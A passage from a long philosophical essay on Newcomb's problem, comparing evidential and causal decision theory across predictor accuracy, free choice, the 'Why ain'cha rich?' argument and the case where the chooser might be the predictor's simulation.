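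Neal points out that the student in the story, which is meant to make two-boxers look foolish, could have worked out before choosing that the box was empty. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, and that Cassandra based her forecast only on the student's course. If she took one box, she should expect the forecast to be wrong. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, as they would if the box were transparent.

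Neal then changes the story so that the student has only just arrived from a career in military intelligence and doesn't know what philosophy students think about the problem. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her choice is now evidence of what the others do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. The conflict between EDT and CDT returns. It weakens again if she suspects that her unusual background makes her atypical, since Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still be very bad at predicting former intelligence officers.

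The condition therefore depends largely on Clara's ignorance. It holds if she doesn't know which category she is in, which is possible if the categories depend on her genes or brain size. It can also hold if she knows her category but has no idea how the people in it choose. Neal calculates how accurate she should expect the predictor to be for her in various cases where its overall accuracy is 70%. If there are two categories of equal size and she knows nothing else that distinguishes them, her estimate should still be 70%. If she is in a category that makes up only 20% of the population, it should fall to about 63%, because the overall accuracy mostly reflects the larger group.

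Private knowledge has a similar effect. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor's two categories are equal in size, but Clara also has a characteristic, shared by a fifth of the population, that the predictor knows nothing about. Her estimate then drops from 70% to about 56%. That breaks the condition as Neal states it, but EDT still recommends one box, since 56% is well above 50.05%. The theories therefore still conflict under small departures of this kind. Cassandra's student is different because she can work out the forecast itself.

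With a disposition predictor, Clara may be in the student's position. If she knows that the scan reads dispositions perfectly and remembers firmly favoring one box on Wednesday, she can infer that the box is full, whatever she does on Friday. Ahmed makes a similar point about Shafir and Tversky's experiment. He argues that if the participants believed the program had detected the causes of their initial inclinations, they could already infer its forecast from those inclinations, and EDT would have recommended taking both boxes. Neal accepts the reasoning but sees little evidence that participants thought the program worked that way. For a disposition predictor to pose a real Newcomb problem, Clara must be unsure what her disposition was on Wednesday. Her uncertainty is more plausible if she had not heard of the problem by then.

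Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, turns this dependence on ignorance into a formula. He imagines a predictor that knows everything the chooser knows and possibly more, and that starts from the same beliefs. It works out its own probability that she will take one box and fills the opaque box with that probability, by tossing a biased coin. Let p be her own probability, before she decides, that she will take one box. She doesn't know the predictor's figure, but she has some idea of how far it might be from hers. Let σ² be the variance of that figure as she sees it. Then

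P(full | one box) = p + σ²/p

P(full | two boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p).

Taking one box is evidence to her that the predictor's figure was high, and this evidence is stronger the more that figure could vary. The chance that the opaque box holds M is higher by σ²/(p(1 − p)) if she takes one box than if she takes both. Hoang proves that she should expect at least as much money from taking one box as from taking both when this gap is at least K/M, or 0.001. This is the earlier test for EDT, with his expression in place of 2R − 1.

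Suppose Clara thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, so p is 0.5. If she believes the predictor knows no more than she does, its figure must also be 0.5 and σ² is zero. Her choice then gives her no evidence about the opaque box, and she can expect $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from both. If she believes the predictor's figure is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, σ² is 0.16. The chance of a full box is then 82% if she takes one and 18% if she takes both, so she can expect $820,000 from one box and $181,000 from both. One box would still have the higher expected payoff if the predictor's advantage were much smaller, with 48.4% and 51.6% as the two equally likely figures.

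So for a follower of EDT, the answer depends on whether she thinks the predictor knows more than she does about what she will choose. Cassandra's student thinks she knows everything Cassandra knows, and she is right to take both boxes. The result doesn't count against CDT, because Hoang compares the expected winnings given each act and deliberately leaves out causal assumptions. The result also assumes that the predictor knows everything Clara knows. Real predictors would know some things she doesn't and lack some of her knowledge. Hoang expects the same general pattern to hold for them but leaves the proof to others.

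### Whether the level of accuracy matters

Nozick wrote that it is "crucial that the predictor is almost certain to be correct", and he presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were 60% accurate. Newcomb did not insist on a perfect predictor.

Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do if the predictor were 60% accurate. A follower of EDT would value one box at $600,000 and both at $401,000, so she should take one box without hesitation. Many philosophers use figures of 90% or 95%, and none of their arguments for one-boxing depends on the accuracy being higher. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 65% of the participants took only one box, although the claimed accuracy was only 92% for one-boxers and 83% for two-boxers. The stakes were about a dollar and the participants had little time to think, so this is weak evidence about what people would do for a million.

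Very high accuracy makes it harder for Clara to believe that she is an exception. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she can suspect that she is in the other 10%. If it is right 99.99% of the time, she would have to believe that she is the one person in ten thousand it gets wrong. But if Neal is right about what near-perfect prediction requires, a predictor that accurate would have to run simulations instead of relying on statistics. The difference between 90% and 99.99% would hardly affect the EDT and CDT calculations, but it might matter to Clara, because she could no longer be sure that she wasn't one of the simulations.

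Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, go further than any of these writers and argue that the accuracy is irrelevant. They think one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor fixes how likely each forecast is given each act, and the chooser fixes how likely she is to take one box. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor fixes how likely each forecast is, and the chooser independently fixes how likely she is to take one box, so that this probability is the same whatever the forecast was. The correct choice is one box in the first game and both boxes in the second. According to Wolpert and Benford, the paradox comes from failing to say which game is being played.

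They prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose R is 0.9 and Clara is equally likely to take one box or two. In 45% of cases the predictor forecasts one box and she takes one, and in 5% it forecasts two and she takes one. So she takes one box 90% of the time when the predictor has forecast it and 10% of the time when it hasn't. Her choice therefore depends on the forecast, but the two-boxer's game requires them to be independent. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above 50%, unless she is certain to take one particular option. This is why they call the stipulation of perfect prediction a "red herring".

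The mathematics is correct, but Neal, answering a 2011 version of the argument, objects that the two-boxer's game is not Newcomb's problem. If choices and forecasts were independent, the predictor would lack the skill that defines the problem. Two-boxers can accept that the predictor has this skill, because they claim only that Clara's choice doesn't cause the forecast, and two things can be correlated without either causing the other. For example, two cinemas on opposite sides of a town may both be full on wet evenings, even though buying a ticket at one doesn't cause anyone to buy a ticket at the other.

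Wolpert and Benford consider it a merit of their analysis that it doesn't use causation, which they regard as controversial. As a result, they can express "my choice doesn't affect the forecast" only as "my choice is unrelated to the forecast". They also point out that their analysis would be the same if the "prediction" came after the choice, even if the predictor just watched the person choose. The order would matter to a follower of CDT, however. If the predictor watched Clara take one box and then put $1,000,000 in it, her choice would have caused the money to be there, so a follower of CDT would take one box in her place.

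## Deciding whether a choice remains once the boxes are filled

*Decision theory when you can't make decisions*, a November 2025 LessWrong post, argues that Clara has no decision to make on Friday, with the predictor gone, even though she thinks she does.

The author starts with the example of getting out of bed. If someone predicts that you will get up tomorrow morning and you do, this doesn't threaten your freedom, because you weren't trying to prove him wrong. But suppose he bets you $100,000 that he can predict, each day for a month, which side of the bed you will get out of the next day, and be right more than 75% of the time. Now you have a strong reason to be unpredictable. The author concludes that if the predictor still wins, you weren't freely choosing your side of the bed.

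Applied to Clara, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The predictor can forecast Clara's act better than chance, however hard she tries to prevent it.
2. If anyone can forecast her act in this way, she is not free over that act.
3. It makes sense to ask what she should choose only if she is free over the act.
4. So once the predictor has filled the boxes, it makes no sense to ask what she should choose. It is like asking which digit an already wired circuit should output.

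The author takes no position on whether people have free will in general. The author also excludes scans made in the last second before an act, on the view that the act has already begun by then and is past the point of choice. If Clara is somehow free, perhaps because someone lied to her about the predictor, the author thinks she should take both boxes. If she isn't, she can only hope to find that she is a one-boxer.

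The post's second example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Using years of observations, an algorithm has very accurately sorted people into groups of "cooperators" and groups of "defectors". Members of a group can't talk to each other. If they all cooperate, each wins $100. If only some defect, each defector wins $200 and the others win nothing. If they all defect, nobody wins anything.

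Suppose the others in Clara's group do what the algorithm expects. If they are cooperators, she wins $100 by cooperating and $200 by defecting, and if they are defectors, she wins nothing either way. Defecting therefore never pays less and may pay $100 more, yet cooperators usually win $100 and defectors nothing. The author thinks the example seems puzzling only because it assumes that nobody can systematically fool the algorithm. Someone with a free choice could behave as a perfect cooperator for years and defect at the last minute.

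### Older versions of the argument

Philosophers were making similar claims in the 1970s. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, considered how the predictor, which he called a "seer", could have built up its record. The player should take one box if the seer secretly removes the money through a trapdoor when she reaches for both, but she should take both if its record is pure luck.

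In two of Mackie's cases, advice is useless. In one, the seer is a hypnotist who makes each player choose whatever fits the boxes it has already prepared. In the other, the seer has infallible knowledge of psychology, and the player's character determines what she will do, regardless of any advice. Mackie found no case with all the features the problem's tellers wanted. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes him as saying that the paradoxical situation is "of a kind that simply cannot occur".

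The cognitive scientist Peter Slezak also thinks there is no right answer, but he blames logic. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, calls it a "pseudo-problem" and borrows a comparison from Richard Jeffrey, who late in life likened it to Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs forever and returns to its starting point. According to Slezak, Clara is really playing against herself, with the predictor as a kind of mirror. He sets out her position in two lines:

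(a) I choose the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts.

(b) The predictor forecasts whatever I choose.

Together, these imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose. This is the same kind of contradiction as "This sentence is false", which is true if and only if it is false.

The derivation is valid, but (a) doesn't describe anyone in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer takes both boxes whether the forecast was one box or two. She would be glad if the predictor had wrongly forecast one box, but she isn't following a rule of doing the opposite of the forecast, and she couldn't without knowing what it was. A predictor can therefore be right about her every time without contradiction. The contradiction also requires (b) to hold without exception, and Slezak's own predictor is right only 95% of the time.

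Slezak thinks Burgess's advice to commit to one box early and take both later is an attempt to outwit the predictor, though Burgess has denied that he recommends tricking anyone. Slezak compares the advice to the old story of a servant who meets Death in the market in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night. But the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel discussed both problems and, according to a *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will*, found a rational choice in Newcomb's problem and none in the Samarra problem, because no choice there would survive reflection. Whichever city the servant settles on, he has reason to wish he had picked the other, whereas a two-boxer who has settled on both boxes has no such reason to switch to one.

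Maitzen and Wilson raise a different objection. They argue that the circumstances supposed to define the problem generate a regress, so the problem is ill-formed and has no solution. A full description of Clara's situation has to say that the contents of the box depend on a forecast of what she would do in that very situation, so the description has to include the forecast again. Slezak replies that circular descriptions can be perfectly intelligible, which seems right here. Two chess players can each think about what the other expects them to do and still make a move without an infinitely long thought.

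### Will not and could not

Premise 2 is most plausible when the predictor is perfect. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig, 1987) quotes an argument about this case by the philosopher Don Locke. Locke argued that once an infallible predictor has made its forecast, it can no longer make a different one. He concluded that the chooser is equally unable to do anything except what the predictor forecast.

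If the predictor never errs, it can't happen that the predictor forecasts one box and Clara takes two. It follows that she will take one box if that was the forecast, but not that she is unable to take two. Suppose a stranger offers Clara $10 for her dog. Her sister knows that she will refuse, and would know it just as well if the offer had come a hundred times. Clara refuses because she loves the dog, and nothing stops her from saying yes.

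A defender of Locke could answer that the sister might be wrong, whereas an infallible forecast is already part of the past and nothing Clara does can change it. But the forecast doesn't make her act. The predictor reads Clara's brain on Wednesday and infers what she will do. If anything rules out her taking two boxes on Friday, it is the state of her brain and of the world around her on Wednesday, which would be the same without the predictor. So if Clara has no choice on Friday, she had none before the predictor arrived, and she has no choice about anything else she does that week.

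Craig makes a related point about God's foreknowledge. If Clara takes one box on Friday, the statement "Clara will take one box" was already true on Wednesday. Her act makes the statement true, so a being that knew all true statements would know this one because of what she does. Craig's reply depends on a predictor that simply knows the future, and Neal's conditions exclude such a predictor. If the predictor works from brain scans instead, Clara's earlier state explains both the forecast and the act, but the forecast itself still doesn't force her to do anything.

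A similar test works for the bed bet. Suppose the person you are betting against tells you each evening which side he has written down. You get out on the other side each morning, and by the end of the month he has lost. You are therefore able to get out on either side every morning. Without his announcement, you still have that ability, but you don't know which side would prove him wrong.

You may lack the ability to be random. People are often bad at making up a random sequence, and a patient opponent can exploit this. A coin would solve the problem. If you tossed one each morning for thirty days and obeyed it, your opponent would have to get at least 23 right by luck, and the chance of this is about 1 in 400. So if you lose the bet, your behaviour probably has patterns that you can't see or can't suppress by thinking. This limits what you can do, but it doesn't show that on any particular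 morning you could have got out on only one side of the bed.

### Better than chance

Premise 2 is much stronger than Locke's claim because it applies to any predictor that robustly beats chance. Someone who knows it is raining can predict better than chance that Clara will take the bus to work instead of cycling. The rain influences her by giving her a reason to take the bus. If influences like this took away her choice, she would have a choice only when she had no more reason to do something than not to do it.

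The same accuracy can also come from different mixtures of people. Suppose a predictor can predict 2% of people perfectly and guesses about everyone else. It is right about all of the 2% and half of the remaining 98%, so its accuracy is 51%. Another predictor might be right 51% of the time because everyone has a slight leaning that it can detect. Even if premise 2 were true of people whose acts someone can always predict, Clara couldn't tell from the 51% figure whether she is one of them.

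The post rejects a reply that many people would make about the sorted prisoner's dilemma, that the algorithm would have foreseen a last-minute change, on the grounds that this reply imagines a world in which people can't change what type of person they are in the moment. But an algorithm can foresee a change without preventing it. As Viger and colleagues pointed out, a good predictor may allow for several changes of mind. If it knows that Clara always comes to agree with her sister after an argument, it can predict that she will change her mind on Thursday night, and she will still have changed it.

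The post contains an example of people who are both free and predictable. The author says that in a world of free agents who all want as much money as possible, the algorithm would do best to forecast that everyone will defect. If the author is right about what such agents would do, this forecast is always correct. The author doesn't conclude that the agents lack free choice, and presumably would say that they could prove the algorithm wrong if they wanted to. So even on the author's view, accurate prediction is not enough to remove a choice. The argument that no choice remains also requires that the prediction would be correct "however hard she tries to prevent it".

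### Trying to defeat the predictor

Neither Neal's nor Nozick's statement of Newcomb's problem includes anything like those words. An accuracy of R = 0.9 describes how well the predictor does with people who want money, not how well it would do against someone trying to be unpredictable. Premise 1 is therefore an addition to the problem.

An earlier LessWrong post, *Newcomb's Problem dissolved?*, describes a chooser called Joe who waits for the predictor to leave and then fires a single photon at a half-silvered mirror. He takes one box if the photon passes through and both if it bounces back. If quantum events are truly random, no predictor can do better than 50% against Joe. The post also covers the view that both outcomes happen, in different branches of the universe, in which case the predictor can't be right in both. The author suspects that Joe could do the same with his brain alone,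 by staying undecided and then following a process that feels random, but does not know whether this would work. Commenters doubted that a decision is random just because it feels random.

If Joe is right about photons, premise 1 is false for anyone with the right equipment. A predictor could do better than chance at predicting people who try to outthink it, but not people who let the photon determine their choice.

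One commenter raised the simpler objection that Joe wants a million dollars far more than he wants to prove the predictor can be wrong, so he has no reason to bring the mirror. In Nozick's version of the problem, the predictor also leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomize. Joe would then get nothing half the time and $1,000 the other half, an average of $500. The author accepts the point about motive and would also take one box, but was interested in whether anyone could fool the predictor.

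Different prizes would give Joe a reason to try to defeat the predictor. In the comments, the author suggests replacing the money with two devices that are worth $1,000 each but $100,000 together. If the predictor is always right, a person gets one device whether they take one box or both, because the opaque box is empty for anyone who takes both. The only way to get both devices is to make the predictor wrong, so everyone would be trying to do that, as in the bed bet.

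A two-boxer in the ordinary problem might also like to make the predictor wrong, but only by having it predict that she will take just the closed box, since that is how she would get $1,001,000. Being unpredictable doesn't help her if it leads the predictor to leave the box empty. Mackie thought the best character to develop, if anyone could, would be that of someone who sincerely intends to take only the closed box and changes her mind at the last minute. But if she has never heard of the problem before Friday, she can't have tried to influence the scan. She takes both boxes for the extra $1,000, whatever the predictor thought.

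### Who settles what Clara does

In the comments on the November 2025 post, one reader defends the compatibilist view that Clara has a choice even if earlier events make her act inevitable. The reader gives the example of several calculators that all show 83 when you enter 71 + 12, although they don't communicate. A person who works out the sum beforehand can predict what they will show. Her prediction doesn't make the answer 83, and she gets it right only by following the same arithmetic.

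The reader thinks of Clara as a decision algorithm running in a body. When she decides, the algorithm computes its result. The predictor can know this result in advance, but only by following the algorithm's steps. Clara doesn't know it yet, so she still has to work through the decision herself. If someone told her the result, she could do the opposite, so announcing "You will take both boxes" to a sufficiently stubborn person would make the prediction false.

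The ability to defy an announced forecast does not show that an agent chooses freely. An electrician could build a circuit that receives a forecast of its own output, 0 or 1, and outputs the other digit, and nobody would say that this circuit makes free choices. The example does show that a forecast does not by itself bring about the act it predicts, whether the agent is a person or a circuit.

A better reason to reject the comparison between Clara and a wired circuit is that her own answer to "What should I choose?" normally leads her to take one box or two. Asking what a circuit should output is pointless because the circuit will do the same thing whatever we conclude. If a good argument occurs to Clara on Friday, she may act on it. A predictor that simulated her thoughts would have foreseen the argument and its effect, and its forecast would have been worse if it had left her thinking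 out.

The author answers that this changes the subject. On the author's account, decision theory is about which of several available acts to pick at a particular time, while the reader is talking about which algorithm is good to be. Nobody disputes that a person with a fixed tendency to take one box will do better than a person with a fixed tendency to take both, but Clara can't go back and pick her algorithm. The reader replies that she doesn't pick an algorithm, because she already is one, and it picks the act. The author responds that if Clara is carrying out a predetermined algorithm, she could not have decided otherwise, so there is no point in asking what she should decide. The author adds that one could also describe her as a collection of atoms, and at that level there would be no decisions to discuss.

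The author is partly right. The reader claims that Clara's deliberation settles what she does, and that by settling this she also controls what the predictor forecast on Wednesday. These claims need separate support. The second does depend on treating her as an algorithm that ran in the predictor's simulation as well as in her own head, and even a sympathizer can hesitate to call this her own control. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* says that the box is full because "The Algorithm one-boxes", but its writer doesn't think that he, as a whole person, can control the past.

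The claim that Clara's deliberation settles her act doesn't depend on whether it controls the forecast. A two-boxer can accept the claim, deny any such control, and tell her to take both boxes. So the charge of changing the subject may count against some arguments for one-boxing, but it doesn't show that Clara has no choice to make.

The author also argues that people who aren't sure whether they are free should take both boxes. If their actions are predetermined, it doesn't matter what they feel they are choosing, and if they aren't, they should take both boxes. So they lose nothing by reasoning as if they were free. The mistake is in the step from "predetermined" to "doesn't matter". In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) defends the possibility of genuine choice in a mechanical, even deterministic, universe. One of his examples is a person deciding whether to cross a busy street. In a deterministic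 universe, whether she crosses now or waits is already settled. But if she concludes that it therefore doesn't matter whether she looks, she may well step in front of a bus. Looking matters because it is one of the events that bring about the outcome.

Other writers describe decisions as discoveries. *Decisions are not about changing the world* describes people as automatons who think they have free choices, and says that what feels like choosing is really learning which possible world they live in. This view leaves out how a person normally arrives at her decision. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting what you will do, which relies on evidence about what is likely, from deciding, which also gives you a view of your future but bases it on your reasons for acting. If Clara remembers that she has always been greedy, she has some evidence that she will take both boxes, but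 she hasn't yet found a reason to take them.

### Two meanings of free choice

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for two conditions. *Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019), a paper on quantum theory, separates them and uses Newcomb's problem as the example.

Independent free choice means that an act has no connection with anything it could not have caused. Let Q be a statement about such a thing, for example "the opaque box is full". Fourny's definition has two parts. The first concerns what would have happened. If Q is true, it would still have been true if Clara had acted differently. The second concerns probability:

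P(Q | A) = P(Q) for each act A.

In words, learning what Clara did tells you nothing about whether the box is full.

Contingent free choice requires only that Clara could have acted otherwise, meaning that she does so in some possible world. The past may be different in that world too. This is compatible with Fourny's further assumption that a perfect predictor's forecast is correct in every possible world.

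Suppose Clara takes one box and finds $1,000,000. If her choice was independent, the box would still have been full if she had taken both, and she would have had $1,001,000. If her choice was contingent and the forecast is correct in every possible world, the predictor would have forecast two boxes, and she would have had $1,000. Fourny concludes that both answers to Newcomb's problem are rational under different assumptions about free choice, two-boxing if the choice is independent and one-boxing if it is contingent and the forecast is correct in every possible world.

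In another of Fourny's examples, a baker called Peter can give Mary a loaf before she pays. If he gives it and she pays, each gains 1. If he gives it and she doesn't pay, he loses 1 and she gains 2. If he keeps the loaf, neither gains anything. With independent free choice, Mary would not pay once she had the bread, so Peter keeps it. With contingent free choice and perfect prediction, she pays, because if she were not going to pay, Peter would have predicted that and kept the loaf.

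This distinction helps locate the error in premise 2. In the post's argument, any robust correlation between the forecast and the act counts as proof that the act isn't free, which is close to the second part of independent free choice. In the running example, the box is full with probability 0.9 if Clara takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. These can't both equal the overall probability that it is full, so Clara's choice fails Fourny's condition, as it would at any accuracy other than 50%. But her choice can still be contingently free, and that allows for everything deliberation seems to need. Clara can consider both acts, find reasons for one, and act on them.

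Fourny's pairing of two-boxing with independent free choice is also too simple when the predictor is imperfect. A two-boxer needs only the first part of the definition, that the box's contents would have been the same whatever Clara did. The two-boxer can reject the second part and agree that Clara's act is good evidence of what is in the box. Fourny argues that if an act is statistically independent of the box's contents, those contents would have been the same had the act been different. The example of the two cinemas that fill up on wet evenings shows that the converse doesn't follow.

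### Perfect, 90% and 51% accuracy

If the predictor is perfect, whether Clara still has a choice on Friday depends on how it achieves its accuracy. If it is Mackie's hypnotist, she has no real choice, because the hypnotist has arranged for her to do what matches the boxes, whatever she thinks. If it simulates her thoughts, her thinking still determines what she does, so she has a choice in the compatibilist sense. But her choice isn't independent in Fourny's sense, so someone who believes that real choices must be independent will say she has none.

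Someone who thinks perfect prediction removes the choice in the moment can't defend the choice of algorithm just by pointing out that it comes earlier. Clara may choose on Monday to become a reliable one-boxer, two days before the predictor examines her. But a second perfect predictor that examined her on Sunday would have foreseen this choice too, so perfect prediction either leaves both choices intact or removes both.

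thiagovscoelho presses a dilemma against anyone who believes she faces such a predictor. If the link between the forecast and her act bypasses her deliberation, she has no decision to make. If her deliberation does make a difference, she can't know that the forecast will match her act without first knowing what she will do. The second half of the dilemma overlooks a predictor that gets its accuracy from following her deliberation. You can know that a good thermometer will show the right temperature tomorrow without knowing how warm it will be. Clara could have the same kind of knowledge about the predictor, if its record and its method were good enough.

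Perfect accuracy rules out two of the four payoffs, so Clara can be sure that she won't leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing. The philosopher Terence Horgan, whose arguments thiagovscoelho quotes, shows that people can accept this and still disagree about what is in her power. A one-boxer can say that Clara has the power to take one box and get $1,000,000, or to take both and get $1,000, but not to make the forecast wrong. A two-boxer can say that if the box is full, she has the power to get $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and if it is empty, nothing or $1,000. Neither of them denies that she can take one box or both.

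Whether both acts count as options also depends on what an option is. Mullen (2018) proposes that a person's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make. By that standard, Clara may have two options even if the predictor is perfect. She can be certain that she is able to decide to take one box and able to decide to take both, and still be certain that the predictor has foreseen her decision.

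If the predictor is 90% accurate, a choice remains in any ordinary sense of the word. One person in ten does what the predictor said they would not do, so the forecast doesn't prevent it. The 90% figure limits how often people in a population change their minds in ways the predictor didn't foresee, but it doesn't show that Clara can't do so. The predictor might be certain about 80% of people and guess about the other 20%, which would also make it right 90% of the time. To apply premise 2 to Clara, someone would have to know that the predictor would do better than chance at predicting her in particular, even if she tried to prevent it. Its record with people who wanted the money can't establish that.

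A predictor that is right 51% of the time makes, on average, one more correct forecast per hundred than a coin toss. It would be absurd to conclude that Clara therefore has no choice. Yet EDT and CDT disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. At 51%, EDT values one box at $510,000 and both boxes at $491,000, while CDT still favors both boxes by $1,000. So even if the post's claim about perfect predictors were correct, EDT and CDT would still disagree about which act to choose in cases where Clara plainly has a choice.

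## Choosing between one box and two in the moment

Some writers would tell Clara on Friday that if she is free, she should take both boxes, and if she isn't, she has nothing to decide. The November 2025 post took this position. Neal finds a similar view in the philosopher John Pollock, who thought that people would have no voluntary choice if a predictor could foresee even their careful deliberation, but that anyone who did have a choice should take both boxes.

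Whether the advice is neutral depends on what "free" means. If a free act must be independent of the forecast, as in Fourny's first sense, EDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes. A one-boxer can accept that recommendation, but it doesn't apply to Clara, because her act isn't independent of the forecast.

Suppose instead that a free act is one she can do or not do, as she decides. Clara may well be free in that sense. But EDT still recommends one box, and anyone who tells her to take both because she is free assumes that only the effects of a free act count. The one-boxer denies that, so the advice begs the question. Two-boxers need a separate argument for judging acts only by their effects.

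### Arguments for taking both boxes

Nozick imagined a friend sitting on the far side of the boxes, where she can see into the open back of the opaque one. She isn't allowed to speak, but whether she sees $1,000,000 or nothing, she hopes you will take both boxes. If you know she would advise this in either case, it seems foolish not to do it.

Pollock's version replaces the friend with a genetic test. The predictor bases its forecast on a gene that has a "one-box" and a "two-box" variant, so Clara could learn what is in the opaque box by taking the test. Pollock claims she should take both boxes after either result. He concludes that she should also take both without the test, and that it would be silly to pay $500 for the test.

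Ahmed replies that Clara faces different problems before and after the test. Before it, her act is evidence of what is in the box. Afterwards she already knows, so her act gives her no further evidence. Taking both boxes can therefore be right after either result and wrong before the test. He says that insisting this change in the evidence makes no practical difference begs the question against EDT.

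His reply is consistent, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose Clara thinks the two results equally likely. If she takes the test, she will then take both boxes and can expect $501,000, the average of $1,001,000 and $1,000. If she skips it and takes one box, her expected payoff under EDT is $900,000. So a follower of EDT should pay up to $399,000 to avoid even a free test. Two-boxers can fairly ask why she should pay so much to avoid learning what has already happened.

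Neal's own argument starts from a medical case. Susan enjoys smoking. She believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion causes both, so quitting would not protect her. Nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke, including defenders of EDT, who usually explain this with the "tickle defense". According to this defense, the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, so once Susan notices her craving, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion.

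Neal then changes the case so that the craving is no longer evidence of the lesion. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, but the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. People with the lesion tend to follow CDT and smoke, while those without it tend to abstain. Susan's decision is now her only evidence about whether she has the lesion, so under EDT it seems she should abstain. Neal thinks she should still smoke, because abstaining can't remove a lesion. He then asks why Clara should treat whatever caused both her choice and the forecast any differently.

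Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd. He argues that if it causes smoking at all, it must do so among people who have never heard of the link with cancer, and for them EDT and CDT recommend the same choice. Neal answers that we can imagine a population in which everyone has heard of it. That seems enough to make the case possible. The case won't convince a reader who would abstain from smoking in Neal's version, and Neal admits that he is relying on intuition.

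### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have a blunter argument, known as "Why ain'cha rich?": if two-boxing were the rational choice, two-boxers wouldn't leave with so little money. Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, regard this as the best-known argument for EDT. They stress that people can know in advance that one-boxing has the better average return. Clara can calculate before she chooses that the average is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, so she can't blame bad luck if she takes both and finds the opaque one empty.

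Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that a good predictor who pays people for being irrational will make irrational people rich, but that this doesn't make them rational. David Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). On his view, the two-boxers never turned down a million, because no million was available when they chose.

Lewis also asked whether a predictor could do the same to one-boxers, by leaving $1,000,000 for anyone it expects to do what EDT calls irrational. He found the story self-contradictory. If Clara hears of this policy and trusts the predictor, the supposedly irrational act is excellent evidence of $1,000,000, so EDT recommends it. A predictor can openly reward what CDT calls irrational but not what EDT calls irrational. This difference follows directly from EDT's definition of a good act as one that is good news, so it can't show that the definition is right,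 though one-boxers may count it in their favor.

*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who accepts the usual verdict on Frankfurt cases has to give up the claim that the million was never on offer. In these cases, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a man does something of his own accord, but a scientist is standing by to make him do it if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise. The usual verdict is that the man has no opportunity to do anything else.

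The two cases seem to be connected by what we hold fixed. If we hold fixed that the scientist did nothing, the man could have acted differently. The usual verdict, that he could not have, depends on what the scientist would have done if the man had been about to decide differently. But if Clara had been about to take one box, the predictor would probably have put the million in it. A two-boxer who says that the million was never available must hold the contents of the box fixed, and so should either reject the usual verdict about the man or explain why the cases differ.

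Neal's "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem helps show why the argument about riches is so hard to settle. The predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population, and fills everybody's opaque box if most people would take one box and nobody's if most would take both. Imagine two towns of equal size. In Easton 90% of people take one box, and in Weston 90% take both.

| | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
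|---|---|---|
| Easton (every opaque box full) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Weston (every opaque box empty) | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both towns together | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Two-boxers are $1,000 richer in each town, but one-boxers are far richer overall because most of them live in Easton. Neal concludes that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument has no force in the impersonal problem, since two-boxers do better within any one population. A one-boxer will answer that someone who doesn't know which town she is in should go by the overall figures in the bottom row, and a two-boxer will reply that leaving $1,000 behind won't move her to Easton.

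The ordinary problem works the same way, with people whose boxes are full in place of Easton and people whose boxes are empty in place of Weston. Each side can cite accurate earnings, but we can't tell which earnings matter unless we already know whether to judge an act by its effects or by what it indicates. *Richness and rationality* similarly concludes that the argument leaves the dispute over CDT unresolved.

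In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) offers two-boxers a way to keep some connection between being rational and getting rich. He has a two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they end up with. By that measure, a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 deserves little credit for it, because the predictor put it there and she passed up another $1,000. But a one-boxer has no reason to accept this measure unless she already thinks that only the effects of a choice count.

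### When Clara might be the simulation

So far CDT has recommended taking both boxes because Clara's act comes too late to affect the opaque one. Neal argues that this reasoning can fail if the predictor works by simulation. Suppose it scans Clara on Wednesday and simulates her that night, before filling the boxes on Thursday. If the simulation is conscious, as he assumes, Clara can't tell whether she is real or simulated.

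Say that Clara puts the chance that she is the simulation at 50%. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real Clara's opaque box, and the real Clara will collect it whether she takes one box or two. So the expected causal gain from taking one box instead of both is

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

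CDT therefore recommends one box. Neal's figure assumes that the predictor fills the box exactly as the simulation chooses. In the running example, a careless assistant fills one box in ten wrongly, so the simulated Clara's choice raises the chance of a full box only from 10% to 90%. That is worth $800,000 instead of $1,000,000, and the total falls to $399,500. CDT would still recommend one box if Clara thought there was only a 1% chance that she was the simulation, because the break-even point is a 1 in 801 chance.

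The argument depends on what the simulated Clara wants. The predictor will presumably switch her off soon after she chooses, so she will never spend any of the money. Neal assumes that she still wants the real Clara to have it. If she cared only about herself, her choice as a simulation would make no difference to her. She should then decide as if she were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone whose thoughts are almost identical to the real Clara's and who can't rule out being the real Clara.

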